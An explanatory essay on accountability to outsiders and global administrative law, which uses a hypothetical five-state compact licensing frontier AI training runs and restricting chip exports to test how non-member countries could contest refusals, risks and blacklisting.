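# Global administrative law and accountability to outsiders, applied to an international AI regime

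## What it means to be accountable to people outside an institution

International organisations, and states powerful enough to act alone, make decisions that affect outsiders, meaning people and governments that are neither members of the deciding body nor represented in it. Writers in international law and political theory disagree about whether the body owes outsiders anything, what it owes, and who could hold it to account. One programme of reform, global administrative law, would have international regulators publish their work, hear from the people they affect, give reasons and submit to independent review, roughly as domestic government agencies do. Other writers put more trust in financial or reputational pressure, and some deny that outsiders have a claim at all.

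International bodies usually answer to somebody, although critics often complain that they don't. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that the World Bank, which lends to governments for development, has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries. When those countries agree with one another, the Bank has to act in line with their interests. This doesn't assure a farmer in a borrowing country that anyone gave her interests due weight, and tightening the donors' control could even entrench the problem.

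This is why the two sides in such disputes so often talk past each other. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) describes Bank officials who see campaign groups as answering to no one, and themselves as answering to supervisors and ultimately to states. The campaigners see a Bank that does not answer to the people its policies affect, and both views can be accurate.

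### Standards, information and sanctions

Accountability is a relation between a power-wielder, which must answer for its conduct, and an accountability holder, which has the right to make it answer. Buchanan and Keohane break the relation into three parts: standards that the power-wielder should meet, information that reaches the holder in a form it can use to compare conduct with those standards, and sanctions that the holder can impose for failure.

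All three have to be present. A regulator that publishes every document it produces is transparent but still unaccountable if its readers can do nothing about what they read. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens takes a similar view in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Neither openness alone nor consultation before a decision meets this definition, because neither includes a judgement that could have consequences for the actor. Bovens interprets consequences broadly, and they only have to be possible. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but can still secure redress, sometimes because a parliament will press the minister who presses the agency.

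Koenig-Archibugi (2010), in *Accountability in transnational relations*, compared these definitions and found that they agree closely, although they come from separate fields. He took this as a strong sign that the core meaning of "accountability" does not depend on a state existing. That matters here because there is no world government to back any of these relations.

Grant and Keohane also require general recognition that the standards are legitimate and that each party has the authority it claims. This condition is harder for outsiders to meet, because a body that has never accepted the right of non-members to judge it can reply that no accountability relation exists. But recognition need not take legal form. When activists attacked Nike in the late 1990s over conditions in its contractors' factories, the company had not necessarily broken any law. The activists objected to inequity,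 and Grant and Keohane hold that a power-wielder may have to answer to standards of that kind, which people articulate across borders without any treaty.

Accountability also comes in degrees. Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, warns that the holder may not know what to ask for, that the power-wielder may not supply it, and that punishing often hurts the punisher too. In the extreme case, accountability is purely formal. Stalin was nominally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, but a member who demanded an account from him would soon have been killed. A holder therefore needs some power of its own, which outsiders mostly lack.

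How narrowly to define accountability is partly a matter of choice, as Keohane (2006) conceded in *Memo for the November 17 Accountability Workshop* to a colleague who wanted a narrower definition. Scholars still disagree about whether pressure from markets, peers and reputation counts as accountability.

### Other restraints on power

Accountability works after the fact. Grant and Keohane illustrate this with two powers in the United States Constitution. The president's veto can stop a bill from becoming law, so it belongs to the system of checks and balances, in which an authoritative decision requires the cooperation of actors with different institutional interests. Impeachment is an accountability mechanism because Congress uses it to judge what an official has already done. The threat of impeachment can still deter abuse, since an official who expects a penalty may refrain. *An Interactionist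 View of Accountability* likewise treats accountability as basically coming after the event, even where monitoring takes place during the conduct.

Bovens complicates this a little by including a forum's use of its veto to block or amend an actor's decision among the consequences the actor may face. The two positions are probably compatible. If a parliament questions a minister about a decision, finds the answers poor and strikes the decision down, the veto is a sanction that follows the minister's account. If the parliament's consent is a step in making the decision, there is not yet a decision to account for.

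A looser version of the same restraint operates outside a constitution. Grant and Keohane call it a negotiation constraint. A government or agency that needs another party's cooperation has to compromise to get it. Such constraints limit abuse, and for fairly powerful states Grant and Keohane think they matter more than accountability does. But they weaken as a state grows stronger, and they depend on the parties wanting different things. Securities regulators or central bankers who meet informally and largely agree may go from cooperating to colluding against everyone else. Negotiation constraints also don't protect outsiders whose cooperation nobody needs.

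Coercion is even further from accountability. A unilateral use of force involves no shared standards and no recognised right to judge, even when politicians speak of bombing a country to "hold it accountable". Hard bargaining is not accountability either. Nineteenth-century states bargained over tariffs and often failed to get what they wanted, but they had joined no multilateral institution and taken on no prior obligations, so there was nothing to hold them accountable for. Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, accepts that force is sometimes the only restraint available, as with al-Qaeda, which shared no values or even a common moral language with its potential victims. He prefers accountability where it is feasible because it regularises restraint without the enormous costs of coercion. The distinction also matters to outsiders because a state that extracts a concession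 by threats keeps it only as long as the threat holds, and gains no right to an answer next time.

### Internal and external accountability

Keohane calls accountability internal when a body answers to those who created it, fund it or belong to it, and external when it answers to outsiders affected by its actions. In a company, for example, the chief executive answers to the board, and the board answers to the shareholders, who can replace the directors or sell their shares. A family living downwind of the company's factory can do neither. If the factory pollutes the air and raises profits, internal accountability may be working perfectly, and Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object to conduct that benefits the firm at outsiders' expense.

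Good internal accountability therefore does not guarantee external accountability, and the two can conflict, even in well-meaning organisations. Keohane (2002), in *Commentary on the Democratic Accountability of Non-Governmental Organizations*, discusses the campaign against fur sealing that Greenpeace initially promoted. Campaigning organisations answer to their members, who are usually privileged people in rich countries and who learn about the organisation's work largely from the organisation itself. The campaign damaged the livelihoods of indigenous hunting communities in the Arctic, who were not paying members.

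The gap between internal and external accountability is narrower inside a democracy, because the citizens who elect a government also live under its laws. Keohane observes that the two would merge if the world were a single liberal democracy and the World Bank one of its agencies. He thinks this is unrealistic because states with money will not hand it over without substantial control over how it is spent. Democracy at home does not close the gap for people abroad, because an elected government has good reason to favour its own voters over foreigners, and a powerful one can withstand foreigners' displeasure. In Keohane's example, the United States was able to withhold its United Nations dues for over a decade.

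Deciding who counts as an outsider with a complaint is harder. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected by a decision were enough to entitle people to take part in it, everyone who buys petrol could claim a place in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* adds that harm is hard to prove, because people who say a policy has hurt them must show that the policy, and not something else, made them worse off. Being affected is too imprecise a test, and it helps to ask what kind of power a body has over the outsider.

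### Four kinds of power over outsiders

An institution may bind outsiders with a rule. Buchanan and Keohane mention the World Trade Organization's policies on intellectual property in essential medicines, which can harm people who took no part in the negotiations. Someone who objects to a rule can at least quote the clause and identify who wrote it and when.

A body may also deny outsiders a good, such as a loan, a market or a component, that they cannot easily get elsewhere. They remain free to act without it, so a supplier can describe its refusal as a private choice. How much power the refusal carries depends on the number of other suppliers, so the same act may be a nuisance in one trade and crippling in another. Denial can also be hard to distinguish from a binding rule. Buchanan and Keohane note that a state has to belong to the World Trade Organization to participate effectively in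 the world economy, and that members must accept a large number of intrusive rules. For a weak state, the disadvantages of staying out create much of the pressure that a command would.

Exposure to a risk is different again, because there may be no decision about the outsider. An oil tanker owner who saves money on maintenance makes no choice about the fishing villages along the route, and may never think of them. The villagers may not know that the risk exists, because the owner holds the facts about the ship. A sanction after a spill comes too late to prevent it, so accountability protects the villagers only if the prospect of paying makes the owner more careful beforehand. This deterrent effect matters more when the possible harm is larger and less reversible.

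Finally, a body may list or rank outsiders. The United Nations Security Council's Sanctions Committee keeps blacklists, which Buchanan and Keohane cite as an example of how global rules can harm individuals. Most of the damage from a listing comes through third parties, such as banks and governments, that act on it. In 2003 the One World Trust, a British research charity, rated eighteen campaign groups, companies and international organisations on how accountable they were, and a low score could hurt them only to the extent that donors, customers or the public took notice. When a listing harms a person or state, the compilers and the banks can each deny responsibility, the compilers by saying they only published information and the banks by saying they only relied on it.

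These kinds of power are often used together, and a listing may well be the reason for a denial. But holding the body to account requires something different for each, because an outsider may have a text to contest, a refusal to contest, or only a suspicion.

### The example compact

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that frontier AI has no single agreed definition. The definition that companies adopted at the 2024 Seoul summit covers highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. A computing threshold is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations, above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. Governments use these thresholds as a stand-in for risk because they often can't learn what a model can do until its developer has trained it.

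Several authors have proposed international controls built on such thresholds. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes barring states from importing advanced chips unless an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. He argues that this could work because the chip supply chain is so concentrated, with only one to three companies involved in many of its steps, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that four would require an authority's approval before training and three would restrict exports of AI chips. Only one of the eight, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would do both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*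 (2026) places the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

In a hypothetical compact among five states, developers in member states need a licence from the compact's authority before they start a training run above a set computing threshold. The five governments also forbid the sale of advanced AI chips to buyers in non-member states. The compact affects three countries outside it. Country A tries to buy chips and is refused. Country B does not want chips, but it bears part of the risk that a licensed system in a member state will cause an accident with cross-border effects. The authority publishes a list of non-cooperating states that includes Country C. None of the three has a seat or a vote in the authority.

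## The case for global administrative law: outsiders are owed fair procedure

Countries A, B and C have no vote in the example compact. People regulated by a domestic agency usually have no vote inside the agency either, and many countries protect them through administrative law, which governs how agencies make decisions. The agency has to give notice of its plans, hear objections, explain the outcome and sometimes defend it in court. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) argued that international regulators were beginning to adopt similar practices, and that lawyers should study them as a single field. The field became known as global administrative law (GAL), and its research programme was based at New York University.

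*U.S. Administrative Law* (Stewart 2005) describes one of the domestic models. An American federal agency that wants to make a general rule publishes a proposal and takes comments on it, a procedure known as notice and comment. A court can later check whether the agency followed the procedure, supported its factual findings with evidence, stayed within its legal powers and avoided using its discretion arbitrarily. American courts first used this review mainly to protect people whom an agency was coercing. They later extended it to a much wider range of affected interests and began to ask whether the agency had answered the material arguments put to it. This wider review is more useful to outsiders because the agency has to answer their material arguments, though it may still decide against them and the judge doesn't choose the policy.

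### Governance as administration

Kingsbury and colleagues start with the factual claim that much of what international bodies do is administration. They define administration mainly by exclusion, as action that is neither treaty-making nor the settlement of a dispute between parties. That leaves the rules that subsidiary bodies adopt, decisions on individual cases, and the many informal decisions involved in running a regime. By this definition, the compact's five governments are not administering when they sign their treaty, but the authority is when it revises the computing threshold, refuses a training licence or puts Country C on a list.

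Many international lawyers rejected this description. They argued that states administer and international bodies only help them coordinate, so global regulators answer to governments, and governments answer to voters and courts. Kingsbury and colleagues thought both links had weakened. National officials often have little to decide when they implement global standards, and some global bodies have too much discretion to count as mere agents of states. Coutinho (2026) supports the first point in *Institutional Authority Without Ratification*, using the international rules for a minimum tax on multinational companies to argue that global standards increasingly come from flexible networks, without any treaty for a parliament to ratify.

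"The Emergence of Global Administrative Law" argues that if this is administration, administrative law should apply to it. The paper defines GAL as the "mechanisms, principles, practices, and supporting social understandings" that affect how accountable global administrative bodies are, especially those that increase accountability. Such bodies should meet "adequate standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decision, and legality", and their rules and decisions should be open to effective review. The definition covers procedure and doesn't set how safe a bank or an AI system has to be.

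It also covers a wide range of bodies, which the authors sort into five types.

| Type | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal international organisation | A body that governments create by treaty or executive agreement | The UN refugee agency, which decides in many countries who counts as a refugee |
| Transnational network | National officials who cooperate informally | The Basel Committee, in which central bankers coordinate bank supervision |
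| Distributed administration | National agencies that carry out an international regime | Environmental regulators that implement biodiversity commitments |
| Hybrid body | Governments and private actors together | The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food safety standards |
| Private body | A private organisation with regulatory functions | The International Organization for Standardization, which had over 13,000 standards by 2005 |

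Real regimes often combine these types. The compact's authority would be a formal organisation, but the officials who turn down Country A's chip orders would work for five national export agencies, which makes them distributed administration. Kingsbury (2020), in *Frontiers of Global Administrative Law in the 2020s*, criticises legal scholars for paying too much attention to the central institution and too little to these national agencies. Such an agency serves both its own government and the global regime, and may not be a faithful agent of either. With the most powerful states, the global body can even act as the agent of the national one. Country A would need to know which of these arrangements it was dealing with before it could direct a complaint to the right place.

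### What the principles require, and how much practice there was

Participation means that people can give a decision-maker their views and information before it decides. Kingsbury and colleagues found versions of this in scattered places. The World Anti-Doping Code gives an accused athlete a hearing. The World Trade Organization's appeal body, in its Shrimp/Turtle ruling, faulted the United States for giving exporting countries no formal chance to be heard. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, let non-member states comment before it listed them. Kingsbury and colleagues found participation rights in only a few areas for general rules, as opposed to decisions about a named party. When the UN Security Council imposed economic sanctions on a whole country, the people who lived or traded there had no procedure for commenting beforehand.

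Transparency supports participation, since people can't comment usefully on a proposal they haven't seen. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization began releasing more internal documents in response to complaints about secrecy. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information, goes further by making openness an obligation. Most of the other steps were voluntary, so the bodies that took them can presumably reverse them.

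Reason-giving requires a body to state the grounds for its decision and respond to the major arguments against it. The authors called international practice outside courts and tribunals "relatively thin". They attributed this partly to the fact that global bodies still made few decisions directly about particular persons. Anti-doping authorities did have to give an athlete a written, reasoned decision. A country that wanted the Security Council to freeze someone's assets had to offer some justification, though only inside the Council. Giving reasons had not become a general practice in rulemaking.

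Review, the re-examination of a decision by a court or other independent body, is among the most widely accepted parts of domestic administrative law. Internationally, it was patchy. Most international organisations let their own staff take employment disputes to a tribunal or similar body, athletes could appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, and the World Bank had its Inspection Panel for people affected by its projects. Review was missing or weak where international bodies held the most direct power over people. The UN refugee agency accepted only internal supervision. When international officials governed Bosnia, Kosovo and East Timor, their organisations refused review by any independent body stronger than an ombudsman.

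The authors also expected GAL to include some standards for the content of decisions. The best known is proportionality, which requires that a measure's harm not be excessive for its aim. Related standards require a rational link between means and ends, the use of less restrictive means where they would be enough, and respect for expectations that officials have legitimately created. Human rights courts routinely apply proportionality, trade law has a version of it, and a Munich court in 1995 criticised an international sports federation for a disproportionate doping penalty. The authors judged that such standards were applied only minimally in many other fields.

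The evidence from 2005 includes examples of each principle in practice, but few bodies followed all the principles, and the examples cluster in sport, trade and development lending.

### Two worked examples: bank capital and athletics

The Basel Committee is the authors' best example of a network that opened its rulemaking. It was not created by treaty, and its agreements are not legally binding. One of its main subjects is capital adequacy, meaning how much of its own funds a bank must keep to absorb losses. Stewart explains that the central bankers agree on a requirement, then apply it at home under their existing powers, generally without new legislation. Domestic procedures, if they apply at all, usually cover only this last step, after the important choices have been made.

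When the committee drew up new capital rules, known as Basel II, it posted drafts on its website, invited comments from interested parties, and gave reasons when it issued new and revised drafts. Kingsbury and colleagues thought this a striking step for a network, because informality is often a network's main advantage. The timing mattered as much as the openness, since comments arrived while the text could still change.

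But the committee offered all this by choice, and Stewart notes that there are generally no courts to review decisions at this level. A commenter who got a poor answer could complain again or turn to a national government. Americans had another channel, because Congress required US regulators to report before agreeing to such groups' recommendations. People in countries with no central banker on the committee had no equivalent. The committee met part of the definitions of accountability that Bovens and Keohane use, because it gave information and justification, but outsiders still had no obvious way to penalize it for a failure.

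Kingsbury's 2020 example, from athletics, is nearly the opposite. In 2011 the International Association of Athletics Federations barred women from women's events if their natural testosterone exceeded a set level. Indian sports authorities excluded the sprinter Dutee Chand under this rule in 2014, and she appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The panel found that the rule discriminated between two groups of women, so the federation had to justify it. The federation didn't have enough scientific evidence to show how much of an advantage higher testosterone gave these athletes, and in 2015 the panel suspended the rule for two years.

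The federation replaced it in 2018 with a rule that left out Chand's sprint distances. Caster Semenya, a South African runner whom the new rule covered, challenged it and lost by a majority decision in 2019, although the panel had doubts about the evidence for some distances. Kingsbury calls the episode classic administrative law because one body made a rule and another tested it for evidence, discrimination and proportionality. He is puzzled, though, that the panels seem to have paid so little attention to how the federation wrote its rules, apparently without any notice and comment. The athletes got a demanding review of the finished rule but had no clear right to a say in writing it, whereas people outside the Basel Committee could comment on its rules but had no such review.

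### Exceptions

Domestic administrative law has exceptions, and Kingsbury and colleagues accept that the global version will need some. One is the immunity of international organisations, which generally prevents national courts from hearing claims against them, whatever their merits. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), workers at the European Space Agency complained that German courts had refused to hear their employment claim. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the immunity, but first considered whether the workers had another remedy, either inside the agency or against the firms that had supplied their labour. This approach gives an organisation that values its immunity a reason to set up its own decent complaints procedure.

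Many domestic systems also apply lighter procedural requirements to national security and central banking. The authors say that how far each exception should extend at the global level needs careful thought, and they point out that both fields had faced pressure for procedure there. The Security Council had accepted minimal standards for its sanctions lists, and the Basel Committee had gone well beyond what a central bank's independence might seem to require.

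By 2020 Kingsbury was more willing to say that procedure can do harm. It takes money and time, it can limit negotiators' flexibility, and in security matters openness may defeat the purpose of the regulation. He suggests looking at the kind of problem a regime exists to solve. In a coordination game, the parties mostly want to match one another's behaviour, as when firms adopt a common technical standard. If few people lose by the choice, formal hearings and review may be pointless or even harmful. Procedure is needed far more in regimes that have to stop free riding, create winners and losers, or impose serious deprivations on people.

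Under this test, there are reasons both for and against fuller procedure in the compact. Its chip ban imposes a heavy loss on Country A, which is a strong reason for a hearing. But the regime would also handle security information, and a detailed explanation of how the authority detects illicit training runs might help someone hide one. Kingsbury recognises this kind of conflict in programmes against illicit activity, where fairness and effectiveness can require different procedures, but he has no general formula for resolving it.

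### Three reasons for having the procedures

Kingsbury and colleagues offer three justifications for GAL, and the choice among them affects who can invoke it. The least demanding is control within a regime. Those at the centre use legal checks to keep subordinate officials and agencies within the regime's rules, as the World Bank's board can use the Inspection Panel to control the Bank's management. This justification works between states that share few values because it takes the existing order for granted, but for the same reason it gives outsiders very little. If the compact's treaty requires the authority to keep chips from Country A, even perfect control within the regime would only ensure that the authority complies.

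A second justification is the protection of rights, usually those of individuals. On this view, anyone harmed by an official's decision, such as a sanction, a refused licence or an adverse finding about their status, should have a hearing, specific reasons and independent review, whether the official works for a government or an international body. This presupposes a good deal of agreement on liberal values. States that don't share them may object, especially if the same standards start to apply to their own administrations.

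The rights could instead belong to states. Administrative law would then stop global officials from overstepping their powers toward member states and third states, those outside the regime. One example is the Financial Action Task Force's consultation of non-members.

The third and most demanding justification is democracy. Domestic administrative law serves democracy by keeping agencies to the statutes that an elected parliament passes. There is no global parliament and no agreed global public, and the authors doubt that states agree enough on democratic standards to build a common administration on them. They concede that there is still no convincing theory of democracy at the global level. For now, they suggest setting the question of democracy aside where necessary and pursuing more limited goals.

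The authors borrow three models of international order from the English School, a tradition in the study of international relations, to explain which justification suits which field. In a pluralist order, which they illustrate with arms control, states cooperate only where they agree, leave their deeper conflicts of value unresolved, and usually implement decisions themselves. In a solidarist order, illustrated by the International Criminal Court, states share enough values to uphold common decisions even when a particular decision goes against them. A cosmopolitan order, illustrated by sport, also draws on markets, private regulators and civil society across borders.

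Protecting states' rights suits a pluralist order because governments don't first have to agree on what individuals are owed or how a society should be run. They only have to accept that each state has a sphere in which global officials may not interfere. One government can base that on the rights of a people, another on the rights of its individual citizens, and both can support the same procedure. Control within a regime requires even less agreement, but it offers outsiders nothing. Among the justifications that do offer them something, protecting states' rights requires the least agreement.

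The authors say little to defend placing arms control in such a world. They observe that the older picture, in which governments regulate their behaviour toward other governments, still has great force in international security. They add that the labels describe how participants understand a field more than any objective fact about it. Even so, administrative review has occurred in arms control. José Bustani lost his post as head of the chemical weapons inspectorate after confrontations with the United States over inspections, and in 2003 an international tribunal upheld parts of his complaint. But he was an insider with an employment claim, and a non-member state would have had no similar way to seek review.

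If governments see the control of frontier AI as a kind of arms control, Country A's best argument under GAL is probably that it should be heard as a state. Its citizens would then depend on their government to speak for them. If a university laboratory needed chips, for example, the government would have to raise the matter, and it might have other priorities.

### Building it from below or from above

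The procedures could come from domestic law (the bottom-up route) or from the international body itself (the top-down route). Stewart describes several ways American law might supply them. Courts could require an agency to hold notice and comment before its officials negotiate abroad, or to explain in its final decision what part it played in the international talks. Much more boldly, they might refuse to recognise a global rule if the body that made it had not met basic standards of fair process. On the top-down route, the international body opens its proceedings and sets up a reviewer. The World Bank's panel is the standard example.

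The bottom-up route has the advantage of using courts, agencies and parliaments that already exist and that global regulators depend on to put rules into effect. It's easiest to apply to networks, because they consist of national officials, and harder to apply to formal organisations and private bodies. Different countries might also impose conflicting requirements on the same regulator. Kingsbury and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty for outsiders, which is that domestic procedures serve a domestic public. Better procedures in a powerful state could give its companies and campaigners more influence over global rules, while people in a state with little influence abroad gain almost nothing. In the compact, strict notice and comment in the five member states would help Country A only if their laws let foreigners take part.

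A top-down procedure could include outsiders from the start, since its designers can open it to states and people anywhere. But someone has to agree to create it, and powerful states tend to distrust strongly legalised regimes, which reduce the influence they have through informal means. A network that adopts formal procedures may also lose the speed and frankness that made it useful. Stewart grants that negotiations are traditionally secret for good reasons, including the fear that domestic interest groups will mobilise to block an agreement.

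Neither route is likely to prevail alone. Kingsbury, Krisch and colleagues (2005) report in *Global Governance as Administration* that Stewart expects GAL to grow through repeated and sometimes confrontational exchanges between the two. For example, domestic courts may threaten to review a global body's decisions, and the body may respond by improving its own procedures. Public crises can have the same effect. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tried harder to be transparent and inclusive after its proposed Multilateral Agreement on Investment failed amid public opposition. In both situations the body had a reason to fear the people who were complaining, and Country A would have to give the authority a similar reason.

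### The programme since 2015

According to Kingsbury's 2020 account, GAL spread between about 1990 and 2015, when the United States and Europe dominated international institutions and those institutions were growing fast. By about 2015 hardly any national politician would champion "global governance", which many people associated with American interests, rule by experts and rising inequality. The United States withdrew from agreements and blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeal body, which had issued the Shrimp/Turtle ruling. Governments largely stopped creating new global legal institutions. Kingsbury says GAL could become a leftover from an earlier era, but he expects it to persist because most existing institutions survive and private regulation is likely to grow. Kingsbury and Stewart's *Global Hybrid and Private Governance*, due in November 2027, examines private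 regulators and those that combine governments with private actors.

He also concedes that GAL scholars have made only limited progress with forms of power that don't look like regulation, such as rankings, forecasting models, algorithms and lists. This weakness is directly relevant to Country C, whose complaint is about a list.

Krisch (2017), in *Liquid authority in global governance*, traces a similar weakness to the "solid" model of authority that most scholars borrow from the state, in which a single institution issues commands. In a related paper, *Structure of Postnational Authority*, he describes "liquid" authority, which is informal, spread over many bodies and quick to change, so its effects are pervasive but it is hard to locate. If he's right, this is awkward for global administrative law, the programme he helped to found, because when authority is liquid it may be unclear who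 has the duty to give reasons.

Critics have also questioned whether GAL is law at all. The answer determines what an outsider can do if it is refused a hearing. If the authority owes Country A a hearing as a matter of law, a refusal is a breach, and a court or another government may be justified in acting on it. If the hearing is only good practice, Country A can call the refusal unfair and ask the authority to reconsider. The legal philosopher Liam Murphy, whom Kingsbury quotes at length, similarly holds that to call a set of norms law is to say that enforcing them would be appropriate where feasible. GAL would add this claim to an ethics for international organisations.

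The usual sources of international law don't settle the matter in GAL's favour. Kingsbury and colleagues admitted in 2005 that treaties seldom deal with administrative procedure and, when they do, usually bind states rather than international bodies. Customary law still forms mainly through state practice. Kingsbury and colleagues also considered *ius gentium*, an older idea of law that grows out of the practice of many kinds of actor, but could not say whose practice should count or how much of it would make a rule. The legal theorist Alexander Somek later objected that much of what GAL scholars describe as legal procedure could equally well be conduct that the law merely permits, a description that fits the Basel Committee's web consultation fairly well.

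Kingsbury's reply relies on a rule of recognition, the test by which the officials of a legal system identify what counts as law. Inside a state, the sovereign's power has in effect already fixed this test. Global regulators often have no sovereign above them, so he thinks the participants in a field can adopt their own test, which can include "publicness", the requirement that law take account of the whole relevant public and address all of it. This would be promising for outsiders if "relevant public" included them. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, accepts that GAL may be law, but only if one gives up legal positivism, the view that what counts as law depends on social facts and not on its merits.

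Other lawyers would rather make these norms part of ordinary international law, whose authority every government already accepts. Kingsbury shares that long-term goal but doubts it can be reached soon. He no longer expects theory to settle the dispute, since the claims are partly about what institutions do. He also admits that fifteen years is "rather a lengthy emergence" for a body of law.

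## Seven mechanisms of accountability, and a dispute over which of them count

A court can review an institution's conduct, a parliament can cut its funding, investors can refuse to lend to it, and similar institutions can stop working with it. Grant and Keohane count all of these among seven mechanisms of accountability. Stewart (2014), in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, accepts four of the seven and argues that the other three should not be called accountability. The dispute is partly about terminology, but an outsider who relies on the longer list may believe it has a right to an answer when it has only some chance of influence.

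### Delegation and participation

Grant and Keohane begin by asking who is entitled to hold the powerful to account. They find two answers in the history of democratic thought. In one, the delegation model, power-wielders answer to those who entrusted them with power. Power is legitimate only if the people entitled to confer it have done so, and only while it serves the purpose they conferred it for. An official abuses power by exceeding the office's authority or working against its purpose.

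In the participation model, power-wielders answer to the people their decisions affect. The argument is that people know their own interests best and care about them most, so ideally each person would decide for themselves. When a decision has to be collective, equal treatment requires giving everyone an equal say. Outsiders usually have to rely on this model because they haven't entrusted the institution with anything.

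Each model has two versions, depending on how much discretion the power-wielder has.

| How people regard the power-wielder | Participation: answers to those affected | Delegation: answers to those who entrusted the power |
|---|---|---|
| As an instrument | Direct democracy: officials do what the people instructed them to do | Principal–agent: the agent faithfully does what the principal wants, like an employee |
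| As an authority with discretion | Populist: a leader acts for the people, who confer more power if they approve of the results | Trustee: the official uses judgement to perform the duties of the office |

The amount of discretion changes what counts as a failure. An agent fails whenever it departs from its principal's wishes, but a trustee may defy those wishes and can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it lay within the office's powers and served the office's purpose. Judges are the clearest example of trustees, because a judge who bent the law to please the government that appointed her would neglect her duty.

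Outsiders may gain something from the trustee version. The World Bank's founding articles mention less developed countries only in a subordinate clause, but by 2003 the Bank's website described poverty reduction as the overarching goal of all its work. Officials who saw the Bank as a trustee could cite that goal when a large donor wanted something else, but they would still answer to the donors and not to the poor.

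The two models lead to opposite judgements of the Bank. Governments created and funded it and backed its credit, and weighted voting gave the major financial powers control of its executive board. According to Grant and Keohane, senior officials who severely antagonised the United States government had to resign, and they cite the Bank's former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz as an example. Under the delegation model, this is how accountability should work. Yet in 2000 the Bank itself called for the "empowerment" of poor people to make public sectors more accountable to them, and the same reasoning could easily justify giving them more power inside the Bank. A Bank accountable to poor people would sometimes make different decisions from one accountable to the US Treasury Secretary.

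The International Monetary Fund faces a similar conflict. The governments whose money it lends expect it to take only reasonable risks, so it makes loans conditional on economic reforms. People in the borrowing countries then call it to account for what the reforms do to them.

Within a democracy, an election satisfies both models, but world politics has no equivalent. The participation model requires a public with a recognised right to take part, and Grant and Keohane find no such public at the global level. No legal institution defines who would belong to a global public, and few people identify with one. In a survey of 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15 percent of respondents identified primarily with their continent or the world.

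Delegation's problem is that it covers too few cases. International organisations received their authority from states, but a theory that tied accountability to delegation would overlook states, companies and campaign groups, which acquired their power without authorisation from anyone who could speak for the world's population. Grant and Keohane conclude that a workable system has to draw on both models and should start from mechanisms that already operate without a world electorate.

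### The seven mechanisms

Keohane had listed eight mechanisms in 2003. The later list leaves out elections, because no global institution of any importance depends on them.

| Mechanism | Accountability holder | Power-wielder | Cost to the power-wielder | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation | Subordinate official | Loss of career opportunities | The UN Secretary-General's authority over staff |
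| Supervisory | States | Multilateral organisation and its head | Limits on its freedom to act, loss of office | The executive boards of the World Bank and the IMF |
| Fiscal | Bodies that provide money | The organisation they pay for | A reduced or restricted budget | Governments holding back their UN dues |
| Legal | Courts | An official or a public body | Anything from reduced authority to a criminal sentence | The International Criminal Court |
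| Market | Shareholders, bondholders and consumers | Firm or government | Dearer capital, or none | Investors' refusal to finance developing countries during world financial crises |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Organisations and their leaders | Weaker ties and less support from others | An independent body's check on Greenpeace's claims about Shell |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Individual or agency | Loss of reputation, prestige or self-esteem | The effect of acting alone on America's power to attract support |

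Grant and Keohane place the hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal mechanisms mainly under delegation. They treat market, peer and reputational accountability as forms of participation, although the participants may be bond investors or rival organisations and need not include the people worst affected. They also warn against applying the categories rigidly. For example, citizens can participate through the courts wherever they can sue, and reputation plays some part in every other mechanism.

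The Greenpeace example dates from 1995, when the group campaigned to stop Shell from disposing of the Brent Spar oil installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace alleged that the installation held 5,000 tons of oil, far more than Shell had estimated. It later admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figures. Greenpeace had no delegated power that anyone could revoke. But a campaign group that raises too many false alarms may lose the attention of the press, its donors and other groups, and it has little power without them.

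Public reputational accountability is the hardest of the seven to define, because it is supposed to work even when the others don't. Keohane's example in 2003 was the United States Supreme Court, whose justices serve for life, have no superiors, don't face voters and can't have their pay cut. But they must justify their decisions in writing, and other judges and scholars examine the reasoning closely. He thinks a devastating critique of an opinion can be a sanction for a justice who cares about her reputation.

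Keohane also applied his list to the UN Security Council. Three of the eight mechanisms hardly applied, since the Council faced no elections, no court reviewed whether its acts were constitutional, and financial markets had little influence over it. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, had some fiscal control because it approved the UN budget. Countries that sent troops had no vote on how the Council used them unless they sat on it, and in the late 1990s almost two-thirds of the military personnel under UN command came from countries not on the Council. He considered public reputation the most important mechanism for a Council that worked well, but much of the Council's business took place in private, where critics could not judge it. People with nothing to contribute presumably had even less influence over the Council than the governments that supplied its soldiers.

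### Which actors answer, and to whom

Grant and Keohane apply the seven mechanisms to different types of power-wielder and reach a ranking that many critics of globalisation would dispute. They judge that multilateral organisations such as the World Bank and the World Trade Organization are probably the most accountable. States supervise them closely, supply much of their money and can remove their leaders. But these organisations are accountable mainly to powerful states, whose policies the critics oppose.

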